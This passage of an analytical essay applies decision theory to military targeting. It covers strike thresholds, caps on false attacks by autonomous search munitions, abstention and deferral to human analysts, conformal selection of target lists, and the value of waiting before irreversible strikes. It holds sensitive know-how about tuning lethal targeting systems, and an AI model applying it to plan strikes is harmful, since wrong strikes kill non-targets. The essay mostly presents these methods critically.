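In the invented district, the odds against membership are 999 to 1, so a 90 percent standard requires evidence about 9,000 times more probable for a member than for a non-member. A flag from the software is 90 times more probable for a member. Analysts would need other evidence to supply the remaining factor of about 100, or about 1,100 for a 99 percent standard.

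Now suppose that nine of the ten members leave the district and the army keeps its old standard of evidence. Evidence that used to mean a 90 percent chance of membership now means 47 percent. If the army still strikes on that evidence, then without anyone deciding to value lives differently, it has gone from treating a wrong strike as being as bad as nine missed targets to treating it as slightly less bad than one.

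### Four limits that lead to different lists

Instead of weighing harm against benefit in each case, planners can limit the share of strikes that are wrong, the number of wrong strikes in a whole campaign, or the false positive rate. To compare these approaches, suppose a city has 100,000 residents, 1,000 of whom are targets, and a system sorts everyone into groups by the strength of the evidence.

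| Group | Targets | Non-targets | Chance that a person in it is a target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 2 | 99% |
| 2 | 200 | 8 | 96% |
| 3 | 200 | 40 | 83% |
| 4 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 5 | 100 | 400 | 20% |
| Everyone else | 240 | 98,510 | 0.2% |

The army starts with group 1 and continues, one whole group at a time, until the next group would break its limit. The last column counts each right strike as +1 and each wrong strike as −9, and does not include bystanders.

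| Limit | Groups struck | Right strikes | Wrong strikes | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most 5 wrong strikes expected in the campaign | 1 | 200 | 2 | +182 |
| Each person at least 90% likely to be a target (L is nine times B) | 1 and 2 | 400 | 10 | +310 |
| At most 10% of all strikes wrong | 1 to 3 | 600 | 50 | +150 |
| At most 1 in 1,000 non-targets struck | 1 to 4 | 660 | 90 | −150 |

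An official could describe either of the two middle limits as "90 percent certainty", but one produces five times as many wrong strikes as the other. The limit on the share of wrong strikes allows strikes on group 3 because the strong cases in groups 1 and 2 keep the average high. Those strikes hit 200 targets and 40 non-targets, so they do more harm than good if a wrong strike is nine times as bad as a missed target. The person-by-person rule misses 600 targets and makes ten wrong strikes, a ratio of 60 to 1, which illustrates DeKay's point.

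The limit on the false positive rate comes from work that the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933. They proved that ranking cases by likelihood ratio and cutting the list where the limit is reached gives the highest possible sensitivity, or share of targets found, for that false positive rate. *Decision Making with Machine Learning and ROC Curves* (2019) restates this result. The approach is attractive because it requires neither a base rate nor a judgement about what a life is worth, and testers can check the limit using non-targets alone.

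Leaving out the base rate is also this limit's weakness. If the city had only 100 targets, the limit would still let the army strike groups 1 to 4, resulting in about 66 right strikes and 91 wrong ones. Each of the other three limits would allow strikes only on group 1, with about 20 right strikes and two wrong ones.

### When every strike passes but the total keeps growing

Only the limit on the number of wrong strikes restricts the total harm. If the army repeats the campaign in 20 similar cities, the person-by-person rule produces 200 wrong strikes and the limit on the false positive rate produces 1,800. A limit of five wrong strikes across all 20 cities would rule out even striking everyone in group 1, because that would produce about 40. Under such a limit, the army has to be stricter about each person as the software nominates more people.

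A defender of the person-by-person rule can reply that the benefits grow as well. If each strike does more good than harm on average, 8,000 strikes do more good than 400, and stopping at an arbitrary number loses some of that good. This is correct if L, B and the probabilities are right. But if the army has overestimated the benefit of killing a junior fighter, it has done so for every junior fighter, so the error grows with the campaign instead of averaging out. The same is true of overconfident software. A limit on the total reduces the damage from such mistakes, if somebody counts wrong strikes honestly. B may also shrink as a campaign goes on, for example if the armed group replaces its losses.

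Israel briefly had a limit of this kind in Gaza, though it covered all civilians at risk, not just people wrongly identified as targets. Ynetnews, summarising an investigation by The New York Times, reports that an order of 8 October 2023 allowed strikes to endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total. The military removed the limit two days later, and officers could then approve any number of strikes they considered lawful. AAP's *Israel loosened rules at start of Gaza war* adds that the military often estimated the danger to civilians with a "crude statistical model" that relied mainly on mobile phone use. From November 2023 the military tightened its rules, including halving the number of civilians officers could endanger in a strike on a low-level target.

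Even the original order limited only the pace of the harm, since 500 people a day is 15,000 a month. After it was removed, the remaining limits on civilian harm applied to each strike separately. Halving the risk allowed per strike does not reduce the total if the number of strikes doubles.

### Weapons that search for targets on their own

The Air Force Institute of Technology, the US Air Force's graduate school, has published studies of how to set a threshold for a weapon when no person checks its choices. The studies cover search munitions, which fly over an area looking for targets and destroy themselves when they attack. A munition that attacks the wrong object can no longer attack the right one, so false positives matter even to a planner who cares only about military success.

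Jacques (2002), in *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis*, writes that the rate of attacks on false targets is the most critical factor in whether these weapons succeed. This rate depends partly on how easily objects fool the weapon and partly on how many of them are in the area. A weapon looking for a missile launcher in a desert would therefore make far fewer false attacks than one looking for a command van near a highway intersection.

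In *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions*, Kish, Jacques and Pachter (2005) chose the threshold to maximise the weapon's chance of attacking a real target while keeping its chance of attacking a false one below a cap set by the designer or mission planner. This resembles Neyman and Pearson's approach, but the cap applies to a whole flight, so the best threshold depends on the number of false targets in the area.

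In one example, a weapon with no cap on its chance of attacking a false target has a 54 percent chance of attacking the real target and a 32 percent chance of attacking a false one. Capping the chance of a false attack at 20 percent lowers the chance of attacking the real target only to 48 percent, so giving up a few real targets can prevent many false attacks. But launching even the capped weapon makes sense only if a false attack is less than about two and a half times as bad as a missed target. That might be reasonable if the false target is a wrecked truck, but hardly if it is a bus with people in it.

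The studies do not separate these cases. In *Establishment of a System Operating Characteristic for Autonomous Wide Area Search Vehicles*, Kish (2005) justifies the cap by imagining the headlines after such a weapon destroys a school bus full of children. But the model's false targets include decoys and objects of little military value as well as non-combatants, and all count equally towards the cap. Weighing harm against benefit would require a separate L for each kind of false target.

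Kish and colleagues also examined whether the weapon should change its threshold during flight. With no cap, the best plan in some of their scenarios is to become less selective towards the end, because a munition that finds nothing is wasted. The evidence about each object is no better by then, so this result comes entirely from an objective that gives no weight to anyone in a false target. A tight cap largely removes the effect. When the mix of real and false targets is the same everywhere, varying the threshold improves the chance of attacking the real target by only a few percent.

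Varying the threshold helps much more when planners know roughly where the target is, because the weapon can stop attacking far from that point, where almost every detection is false. In the example for this case, a weapon with one threshold for the whole area can meet a 20 percent cap only if the threshold is so strict that the weapon has a 6 percent chance of attacking the target.

Rosario (2007), in *Optimal Sensor Threshold Control and the Weapon Operating Characteristic*, calculated the best achievable chance of attacking the real target for each cap on attacks against false targets. That chance falls as the number of false targets rises. Loosening the threshold too far also reduces it, because the weapon tends to be used up on a false target first. When the number of false targets is uncertain, Rosario recommends overestimating it, because an underestimate could lead the weapon to exceed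 the cap, while an overestimate keeps it within the cap but makes it miss some real targets.

Sometimes no threshold meets the commander's requirements. In a hypothetical case from Kish, a commander wants more than a 50 percent chance of attacking the target and less than a 30 percent chance of attacking a false target. The available weapon cannot achieve both, so the commander has to accept a higher chance of a false attack, accept a lower chance of success, or not use the weapon.

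These results come from mathematical models with assumed numbers. Rosario reports that a detailed simulation agreed closely with the theory, which supports the mathematics but doesn't show that planners know what is on the ground. Rosario expects planners to get the density of false targets from readily available intelligence, which seems optimistic given how poorly crews in the Patriot and Gettysburg shootdowns judged what was in the air around them. The cap also applies to each weapon separately, so 500 weapons with a 10 percent cap could make 50 false attacks.

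### Objections to the calculation

Every threshold implies a ratio of L to B, whether or not anyone states it. This is the usual reply to the many people who object that no formula can measure the value of a life. A commander who refuses to discuss what a civilian's life is worth, but strikes at 90 percent, still acts as if a wrong strike were no worse than nine missed targets. The only way to avoid a finite ratio is to demand complete certainty, which would mean never striking.

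The reply is sound, but it shows only that a ratio can describe any threshold, not that a commander should choose the threshold by maximising benefit. The difference matters when a suspected target is unusually valuable. Suppose the army requires 90 percent certainty for a junior fighter, and killing a senior commander would do ten times as much good. Maximising benefit then requires only 47 percent for the senior commander, so it permits killing someone who is probably not the commander. Anyone who believes that each person is owed high certainty before being killed will reject that result, however large B is.

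An army can set a minimum probability for a strike that applies however valuable the target is, though it gives up some expected benefit by doing so. The people who want to carry out a strike are often the ones who estimate its benefit, and a fixed minimum prevents them from lowering the threshold by overestimating it. DeKay quotes the US Supreme Court's view that courts have to set a standard of proof in advance for a type of proceeding, not case by case. Choosing the number is still hard. *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory* (2026) describes Blackstone's remark as support for a criminal standard somewhere between 90 and 99 percent. The implied harm of a wrongful conviction, relative to that of a wrongful acquittal, is eleven times greater at the top of that range than at the bottom.

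L and B are guesses, but a rough guess is often enough. In the city above, any ratio of L to B between 5 and 25 leads the army to strike only groups 1 and 2, so people who disagree a good deal about values could still agree on the targets.

Errors in the probability can do more damage. The Air Force's experimental program reported 90 percent confidence when it was right about 25 percent of the time, so it overstated the odds of being right by a factor of 27. If analysts think there is an even chance that a stated 98 percent is correct and an even chance that the true figure is 60 percent, they should use the average, 79 percent, which is too low for a strike under a 90 percent standard. The rule as stated also compares striking only with never striking, which leaves out the option of waiting for better evidence.

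The hardest objection to answer is that the army chooses L while other people suffer the consequences. Laudan (2008), in *The Elementary Epistemic Arithmetic of Criminal Justice*, suggests a useful test for criminal courts, comparing an innocent person's risk of being wrongly convicted with the same person's risk of becoming the victim of a criminal whom a court wrongly acquitted. The same citizens face both risks, so they have reason to want a balance between them.

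In the city, the result of the test depends on whom the fighters attack. Under the person-by-person rule, the army wrongly strikes 10 of the 99,000 residents who are not targets, so each of these residents has about a 1 in 10,000 risk of being struck by mistake, plus the risk of being killed as a bystander. If the 400 fighters the army kills would otherwise have murdered hundreds of residents, the residents might accept that risk. If the fighters attack only foreign soldiers, the residents bear the risk while the soldiers get the benefit, so the residents have no reason to accept the army's choice of L.

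## Systems that may decline to decide

A commander who is only 60 percent sure of a target can ask for more evidence instead of striking or giving up. Engineers can build a similar option, called abstention, into a classifier. When the system abstains, it leaves the case unlabeled and refers it to a person or for further data collection. Several methods also attach a statistical guarantee to the labels the system does assign. Most of these guarantees offer little assurance about rare targets, even though an army would want that assurance before an irreversible act.

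### Chow's rule

Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, worked out when a machine that reads printed characters, some of them badly degraded, should reject a character instead of guessing. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* credits a 1970 paper by Chow with the version that assigns one penalty to a wrong answer and another to a rejection, where the best strategy minimizes the expected total penalty. If the penalty is 1 for an error and 0.1 for a rejection, the machine should answer only when its chance of being wrong is below 10 percent.

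In targeting, p is again the probability that a person is a target, L is the harm of a wrong strike, and B is the benefit of a right one, which the army loses if it misses a target. The loss from declining is d, which includes the analyst's time and the risk that a target escapes in the meantime.

| Decision | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Label as target and strike | (1 − p) × L |
| Label as non-target | p × B |
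| Decline and investigate | d |

Declining has the smallest expected loss when:

d ÷ B < p < 1 − d ÷ L

Suppose a wrong strike is nine times as bad as a missed target, and an investigation is a twentieth as bad as a missed target. The system should then decline to decide whenever the probability of membership is between 5 and 99.4 percent. Without the option to decline, the army would strike at 90 percent, so being able to investigate at so little loss raises the probability it should require before striking. In the invented district, people on the list have an 8.3 percent chance of membership on average, which is enough to justify an investigation. The delivery driver's corrected probability was about 1 percent, so the army should leave the driver alone.

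*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposes a separate cut-off for each class.

### When declining is only a higher threshold

If nobody follows up on a declined case, the army does not strike, so declining loses p × B, as much as labelling the person a non-target. The band between 5 and 99.4 percent disappears, and the army is back to a single threshold at 90 percent. If the army ignores the uncertain cases, software that sorts people into "target", "uncertain" and "non-target" may still be safer than what the army had before, but the army could get the same result by raising the threshold.

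Military software has allowed the answer "unknown" for decades. In a US Air Force thesis, *Automatic Target Recognition User Interface Tool*, Kerns (2007) compared five algorithms that label a detected object. All five use the same scores from a separate detection system. Four scores measure how closely the object resembles each of four kinds of target, and a fifth measures its resemblance to clutter, such as trees and animals. Two algorithms always label the object as one of the four kinds of target or as clutter. The other three can return "Unknown", for example when the best score is below a minimum or too close to the second-best.

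When an algorithm identifies an object as clutter, the pilot's display shows no symbol. Kerns generally treats "Unknown" as equivalent to clutter, and if the display does the same, the pilot sees no symbol for either. But Kerns also points out that "Unknown" can mean either that the object resembles nothing in the software's library or that it resembles two kinds of target equally well. In the second case the object deserves another look, and the display could prompt one by showing the word "Unknown" or by alternating between the two symbols.

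The city of 100,000 used earlier to compare limits also shows how much a follow-up can add. The army strikes only people who are at least 90 percent likely to be targets. It hits 400 targets and 10 non-targets, all from the two groups with the strongest evidence. A third group contains 200 targets and 40 non-targets, and a fourth contains 60 and 40, so the army strikes nobody in either.

Suppose analysts can check people using new evidence that clears 95 percent of non-targets and wrongly clears 5 percent of targets. The errors in these checks are conditionally independent of the software's. In the last column, a correct strike scores +1 and a wrong one −9, and nothing is subtracted for the checks.

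| Follow-up | People checked | Right strikes | Wrong strikes | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 400 | 10 | +310 |
| Groups 3 and 4 | 340 | 647 | 14 | +521 |
| Groups 1 to 4 | 750 | 627 | about 5 | +587 |

Checking the third and fourth groups adds 247 correct strikes and only four mistaken ones. Also checking the first two groups gives up 20 correct strikes but prevents nine or ten mistaken ones. An army that sends analysts only the doubtful cases therefore misses part of the benefit, because some people above the strike threshold are also worth checking.

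The gain disappears if the analysts reread the data that the software used. If they pass 80 percent of the non-targets instead of 5 percent, someone in the third group who passes is 86 percent likely to be a target, up from 83 percent, which is still too low for a strike. Even a good check can be pointless if no result could change the decision. In a fifth group of 100 targets and 400 non-targets, passing the check raises the probability from 20 to 83 percent, which is also too low for a strike. The army should investigate these 500 people only if it is prepared to do more than one check.

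Other military researchers have treated "unknown" as a reason to look again. *Markov Sequential Pattern Recognition* (Koch, Haschke and Malone, 2004) combined an unknown class with a method that keeps taking observations until it can decide. In *Optimization of Automatic Target Recognition with a Reject Option*, Laine (2005) found that performance depended on the number of looks, the base rate, the acceptable error rates and how many rejections the user would tolerate.

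Albrecht (2005), in *Combat Identification with Sequential Observations, Rejection Option, and Out-of-Library Targets*, included objects in the tests that were of kinds the classifier had never been trained on. In some of these tests, a classifier that modelled how the observations changed over time met the user's requirements at 25 percent of the possible threshold settings, compared with 1 percent for a classifier that matched templates. Having more usable settings makes it easier to find one, but somebody still has to choose it for the right base rate.

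### Error and coverage

Two measures describe a system that may abstain:

coverage = cases answered ÷ all cases

error on answered cases = wrong answers ÷ cases answered

Neither error nor coverage means much alone. Kerns notes that an algorithm could avoid every false positive and false negative by calling everything "Unknown". Researchers therefore plot error against coverage. As the system answers more cases it is less sure about, coverage rises and error usually does too.

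*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to choose a point on this curve. The user can set a maximum error and seek the highest coverage, or set a minimum coverage and seek the lowest error. A minimum coverage is risky in targeting because the system has to answer the required share of cases even if smoke or bad weather makes every image doubtful.

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, developed a way to cap a classifier's error rate on the cases it answers, with a statistical guarantee. They sorted about 5,000 labelled images by a trained classifier's confidence and tried a cut-off in the middle. They then counted the errors above the cut-off and calculated the highest true error rate still plausible given that count. If this rate was below the maximum, they lowered the cut-off so the classifier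 would answer more cases; otherwise they raised it. Each step halves the remaining range, so 13 steps are enough for 5,000 images. To keep the overall guarantee valid, they divided the permitted chance of failure among the steps.

The classifier was wrong about 6.5 percent of the time when it had to sort every image into one of ten categories. When it could decline images to keep its error to at most 1 percent, it classified 79 percent of new test images and was wrong on 0.9 percent of those. On ImageNet, a much harder collection, Geifman and El-Yaniv could guarantee with 99.9 percent confidence an error of at most 2 percent while classifying almost 60 percent of the images. There, an answer counted as correct if the true label was among the classifier's five best guesses.

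A classifier that is right on 90 percent of all cases could answer 90 percent of them without an error if its confidence ranked every right answer above every wrong one. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, found that real classifiers fall well short of this ideal. Rescaling the confidence to match how often the classifier was right barely helped, because it hardly changed which cases ranked highest. Averaging five separately trained networks helped most.

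Part of the shortfall comes from the data. If the delivery driver's phone records look exactly like a member's, no method of ranking those records can separate the two people. Rabanser and Papernot also count all errors equally and leave weighting them differently to future work, so their results do not show how well abstention would prevent wrong strikes.

### A low error rate and a bad list

Suppose a system answers 10,000 cases and makes 10 errors, an error rate of 0.1 percent. If it correctly flags five targets and all 10 errors are false positives, only 5 of its 15 flags are correct, a precision of 33 percent. The system would still meet a 1 percent limit on error. The program that flags nobody in the invented district would also meet that limit, and Geifman and El-Yaniv's method would let it answer every case.

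The method is more useful if engineers apply it only to flagged cases, because the error on those cases is the share of flags that are wrong. But to be 95 percent confident that at least 90 percent of flags are correct at a cut-off chosen in advance, they need 29 flagged cases with known answers, all of them real targets. The district has only ten real targets.

Conformal prediction, another widely used method, has the same weakness. It returns a set of possible labels instead of a single answer. For each new case, it measures how badly each label fits and drops any label that fits worse than 99 percent of the correct labels in a collection of known cases. The system has answered if only "target" remains and has abstained if both labels remain.

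If the known and new cases come from the same population, the set will contain the true label at least 99 percent of the time, averaged over all cases. But that allows 100 errors among 10,000 people, and the district has only ten members. The system could omit the correct label for all ten and still meet the guarantee.

Jin and Candès (2022), in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values*, demonstrated this problem with real data. They searched thousands of molecules for the 3 percent that were active against HIV, selecting every molecule for which "active" was the only remaining label. With a 90 percent guarantee, about 80 percent of the selected molecules were inactive. Even with a 99 percent guarantee, more than 35 percent of those selected were inactive.

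Engineers can instead calibrate each class separately, so that the guarantee holds for targets and for non-targets. This prevents the system from failing on every target, but the system needs at least 99 known targets before it can rule anyone out with a 99 percent guarantee. With the seven couriers that the NSA had for SKYNET, such a system could rule people out with a guarantee of at most 87.5 percent.

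A separate 99 percent guarantee for non-targets does not ensure good precision either, because it allows the same 1 percent false positive rate that makes most flags in the district wrong.

### Limiting the share of false names on a list

Jin and Candès proposed conformal selection, which limits the expected share of non-targets among the selected cases. This is the quantity that matters for a target list. One version works as follows:

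1. For each candidate, count the known non-targets that score at least as high, add one, and divide by the number of known non-targets plus one. The result is small if few non-targets look so suspicious.
2. Sort the candidates from the smallest result to the largest.
3. Find the longest list on which every result is at most q × R ÷ m, where q is the permitted share of false names, R is the length of the list and m is the number of candidates. Select that list, or nobody if no list qualifies.

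With 10,000 candidates and a 10 percent limit, a list of 100 people qualifies if every result on it is at most 0.001. About ten in 10,000 non-targets would have results that low by chance, equal to a tenth of the list.

This calculation requires no known targets, which is a great advantage when targets are scarce, but it does require many known non-targets. *Conformal Selection under Prevalence Shift* (Choi, 2026) shows that with too few, the method can only select a long list or nobody. With 999 known non-targets, the smallest possible result in step 1 is 0.001, so the shortest possible list in the district has 100 names. Since the district has only ten members, at least 90 percent of the names on any such list would be wrong.

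The 10 percent guarantee still holds, because it is an average over repeated searches and an empty list counts as having no false names. By Choi's formula, the method would return a list at most about 11 percent of the time. When it did, about 90 percent of the names would be false, not the 10 percent a commander might assume. To return a list of ten members and one non-member, the method would need about 9,100 known non-members. Choi calculates that even at a base rate of 1 percent, finding nearly all the targets in a large population takes at least 900 known non-targets, however good the scores are.

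The original method can also calibrate on known targets and non-targets together. This is dangerous when targets are more common among the known cases than in the population. In Choi's example, non-targets make up 20 percent of the known cases but 80 percent of the new ones, and a 10 percent limit can produce a list that is nearly 40 percent false. If half of the known cases were targets and the army then searched the district, the same limit could allow about 20 percent. Calibrating only on non-targets avoids this problem if known and new non-targets have similar scores.

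A limit on the share of false names suits drug discovery, where Jin and Candès use it to keep laboratories from wasting money on false leads. *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) contrasts it with a limit on the chance of selecting any false case, which suits highly risk-sensitive uses. A surveillance list resembles a list of molecules for further testing because there is time to correct a mistake, though the mistake wastes effort and intrudes on someone's life. A strike list needs something closer to the stricter limit. If the army wanted at most a 10 percent chance of listing any false name among 10,000 people, it could list a person only if their result in step 1 was no higher than 1 in 100,000, which requires at least 99,999 known non-targets.

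A commander also cannot compare lists from several procedures and choose the one with the most names. Choi warns that the guarantees do not cover a procedure chosen that way. *Beyond Fixed False Discovery Rates* (2026) develops a form of conformal selection for users who want to set the limit after seeing the results.

### Sending cases to a person

Chow's rule assigns a fixed penalty to each declined case, but the right penalty depends on how good the reviewer is. Learning to defer addresses this by training a system to decide which cases to answer itself and which to refer to a person. *Predict Responsibly* (2017), an early paper on the method, aimed to make decisions fairer as well as more accurate. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) shows how to use samples of an expert's past decisions to train a classifier together with a "rejector", which chooses the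 cases to refer.

The training minimises the sum of the machine's errors on the cases it decides and the person's errors on the cases it refers. If the machine is 85 percent likely to be right about a blurred vehicle and the analyst is 95 percent likely, the case goes to the analyst. If the analyst is only 70 percent likely to be right, the machine decides. That rule may suit photo sorting, but when both are this unreliable, an army should get better evidence or not strike.

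The training also requires the true answer for each case. If an army uses its analysts' past verdicts as the true answers, the analysts will appear to have made no errors, and the system will learn to rely on them too much.

Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) write in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* that most methods ignore reviewers' fatigue. They cite a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, when about 50 is typical. Their system tracks how many cases the reviewer has handled and takes over more as the reviewer's performance declines. On several image collections, it was more accurate than earlier methods at the same coverage.

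These tests simulated fatigue. In one example, the reviewer's accuracy rises from 90 to 100 percent and then falls towards 70 percent. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) simulates experts who drift between perfect accuracy and random guessing and are not always available. These studies show that a system can adapt to unreliable reviewers, but they did not measure how quickly analysts in a targeting cell tire. One danger for targeting is that handing cases back to the machine when people are exhausted removes human review when a campaign is most intense.

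A queue creates a similar problem. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model that can refer questions to experts who are always right but can answer only so many at a time. The model refers a question if the expected loss from its own error exceeds the loss from the review plus the delay it causes. Suppose an error is a loss of 1. If a referral is a loss of 0.02 when the queue is short, the model refers every question it is less than 98 percent likely to answer correctly. If that loss rises to 0.2 as the queue grows, the model refers only questions it is less than 80 percent likely to answer correctly. When the queue is full, it has to give its own answer, however doubtful.

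This may be sensible for customer support, one of the uses Saketos and colleagues have in mind. In targeting, it would lower the standard for a strike because analysts were busy. The safer rule is that a case waiting for review is not a target. A backlog would then lead to missed targets instead of wrong strikes, although commanders might respond by rushing the reviews. An enemy could also use decoys to create a backlog. If 20 analysts each check ten cases a day and decoys generate 300 referrals, the queue grows by 100 cases a day.

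The experts' answers are also the only way for this system to learn how reliable it is. If it does well on the first few cases of some kind, it may stop referring such cases and so never get the answers that would show its early success was luck. Saketos and colleagues solve this by using a pessimistic estimate of the system's accuracy until experts have reviewed enough cases. An army could do the same, and could also send analysts a random sample of the cases in which the software's confidence is highest.

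### Unfamiliar data and deception

All these guarantees assume that the cases used for calibration resemble the ones the system will be used on. Rabanser and Papernot tested image classifiers on deliberately corrupted pictures and on cancer images from a hospital that had supplied no training data. As the data became less like the training data, declining the cases with the lowest confidence scores became less effective at avoiding errors, and the classifiers became "over-confidently wrong".

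A system may also remain confident when much of its evidence is missing. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) reports that the confidence of Google's Gemini changed only modestly when it received a third as many video frames. If an analyst were watching drone video through a failing data link and the missing frames contained the decisive evidence, the system's confidence would need to fall much further.

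No method can remove this problem completely. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) explains that a guarantee covering every possible change in the data requires either assumptions about the change or the option to withhold answers. Some methods can reject an entire new set of cases. The military equivalent would be to stop using the software in a new area until someone has tested it there.

Choi recommends such a test on a random sample of the new population, after investigators have established the true labels in that sample. Conformal selection can then calibrate on that sample alone. In a city of 100,000 with 1,000 targets, investigating about 1,000 random residents would be enough for a list of 1,000 names with a 10 percent limit. In the district, a list of 11 names would require a sample of about 4,800 of the 10,000 adults, even though the software would then screen only the rest. In investigating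 that sample, the army would already have found about half of the members without the software.

Older data from elsewhere can enlarge the sample, but Choi shows that correcting for possible differences in the older non-targets' scores cancels the gain. The corrected method never selects anyone whom the new sample alone would have excluded.

Deception undermines the same assumption. The United States Air Force Scientific Advisory Board's *Report on Automatic Target Recognition* says that no single sensor can reliably detect all kinds of target through camouflage and deceptive clutter. Choi gives a worst case in which the real targets all have very low scores and 1.5 percent of the non-targets in a population of 2,000 score higher than any non-target in the calibration data. The expected share of false selections is then at least 82 percent, despite a 10 percent limit.

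A milder version is still harmful when targets are rare. If 1.5 percent of the non-members in the district scored as high as the ten members, a list of all the high scorers would include about 150 non-members and be 6 percent correct. These non-members could be decoys, but they could also be reporters or delivery drivers whose work had changed since the calibration. The system would not abstain on any of them, because it would be confident about every one. It would also not abstain on a fighter who leaves the phone at home and is labeled "non-target" with equal confidence.

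### Errors that differ between groups

A list can meet an overall limit on errors even when the error rate is much higher for some of the people on it. Suppose a list of 1,000 names includes 900 people from a majority community, 45 of them non-targets, and 100 from a minority, 55 of them non-targets. The list meets a 10 percent limit, but 55 percent of the minority members on it are there by mistake.

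Engineers can apply a separate limit to each group, as in earlier work cited by Jin and Candès. But they then need known non-targets from each group, and someone must decide in advance which groups matter. Rabanser and Papernot describe a test that can reveal problems nobody thought to look for. Engineers train a second model to predict the classifier's errors. If that model predicts them better than the classifier's own confidence does, the confidence is misleading for some kinds of people or objects. The test requires cases with known answers, and there may be too few from a small minority to reveal the problem.

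Declining more often in the minority community would prevent some wrong strikes, but it would also refer more of its members to analysts. They may never notice if the follow-up only means rereading a file. But if it involves watching homes or detaining people for questioning, the minority community will bear more of that burden because its data is less reliable, and most of the people affected will be non-targets.

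## What irreversibility adds to the decision

An army that refers a doubtful case to an analyst can still strike the next day, but if it strikes first, nothing the analyst finds can undo the strike. The rule for setting a strike threshold does not account for the option of waiting.

Irreversibility differs from severity. Wrongly imprisoning someone for ten years is severe, but a court that discovers the mistake after two years can still prevent the other eight. A wrong strike is also severe, and nothing the army learns afterwards can help it reduce the harm.

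### The value of waiting

Suppose an army is 97 percent sure that a person is a target. A right strike has a benefit of 1, and a wrong one does 20 times as much harm. The required probability is 20 ÷ 21, or 95.2 percent, so the rule permits a strike. On average, striking now is worth:

0.97 × 1 − 0.03 × 20 = 0.37

The army could instead watch the person for another day and strike only if the new evidence supports the suspicion. Suppose that 95 percent of targets and 10 percent of non-targets would pass this check, and that there is a 20 percent risk that the person, target or not, gets away in the meantime. Waiting is then worth:

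0.80 × (0.97 × 0.95 × 1 − 0.03 × 0.10 × 20) = 0.69

Waiting loses about a quarter of the targets, but it cuts wrong strikes from 30 in every 1,000 such cases to two or three. It is the better choice unless the risk of escape exceeds about 57 percent.

To isolate the effect of irreversibility, suppose the army could detain the person at once, with the same benefit if right and the same harm if wrong, and could undo all the harm by releasing anyone who failed the check. Nobody could escape during the check, so detaining first would be worth 0.86. Acting at once would now be better than waiting instead of worse, even though an uncorrected mistake would be as severe as before. In reality, release does not undo all the harm, but detaining first is still better than waiting if a detention that ends in release does less than about a third of the full harm.

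Economists developed this argument for forests and wilderness. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) showed that preserving a natural area has extra value if its owner may later learn what it is worth, because development would destroy it for good. *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) considered a ring road around Paris that would cut through public forests. It proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they care only about the average result. An army makes the same mistake if it strikes because 0.37 is greater than zero.

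The OECD calls the value of information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment "quasi-option value". In the example, waiting without learning anything would be worth 0.80 × 0.37, or 0.30, so the chance to learn adds 0.39. *Information and the concept of option value* distinguishes this from the value of information in the decision as a whole. In the example, that value is 0.32, which is how much the check improves on striking now, the best choice without it.

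The theory does not always hold when the choice is a matter of degree, such as how much pollution to allow. According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, but not if people are very reluctant to shift benefits from one period to another. A strike on a person is a simpler case because it is all or nothing.

The benefit of waiting depends on how sure the army already is. The next table uses the same check and harm, and its middle columns assume a 20 percent risk of escape.

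| Chance that the person is a target | Value of striking now | Value of waiting | Risk of escape below which waiting is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | −1.10 | 0.52 | 100% |
| 95% | −0.05 | 0.64 | 100% |
| 97% | 0.37 | 0.69 | 57% |
| 99% | 0.79 | 0.74 | 14% |
| 99.5% | 0.90 | 0.75 | 4% |

With a 20 percent risk of escape, the army should strike without waiting only if it is more than 98.7 percent sure. But waiting is justified only if it brings new evidence. If analysts spend the day rereading the records behind the original flag, and so wrongly confirm 80 percent of non-targets as targets, waiting is worth only 0.35, slightly less than striking at once.

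### Collecting evidence until there is enough

The army may need more than one further look. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, developed a test that does not fix the number of observations in advance. After each observation, the tester multiplies the likelihood ratios of all the evidence so far. The tester decides that the person is a target if the product rises above an upper bound, and that the person is not if it falls below a lower bound. Otherwise, the tester makes another observation. Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

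The list from the invented district has nine members of the armed group and 100 non-members. Suppose the army watches each person by drone, and that members do something suspicious on 60 percent of days and non-members on 20 percent. A suspicious day then multiplies the odds of membership by 3, and a quiet day halves them. If the army strikes only at odds of 20 to 1, the evidence has to multiply the initial odds of 9 to 100 by about 222. If it clears people at odds of 1 to 1,000, the evidence has to divide the initial odds by 90. Five suspicious days in a row would be enough for a strike, and seven quiet days in a row would be enough to clear someone. Most people would have a mixture, and a decision would take about two weeks on average.

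A non-member has at most a 1 in 222 chance of ever reaching the upper bound, however long the watch goes on. The army would therefore expect to strike fewer than one of the 100 non-members, and it would identify nearly all nine members if they stayed in place. Without a bound set this way, an analyst who kept watching until something looked suspicious would eventually suspect almost anyone.

This guarantee fails if the observations share a cause. If an analyst counts each of the delivery driver's daily trips past a member's house as a separate suspicious day, the driver reaches the upper bound in one working week, although the last four trips add almost no evidence to the first.

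The test also has to allow for the danger of delay. If every extra day gives a target another chance to escape or attack, the army has reason to bring the bounds closer together and accept more errors. It can move them further apart when watching is safe and takes few resources.

### Tactical patience

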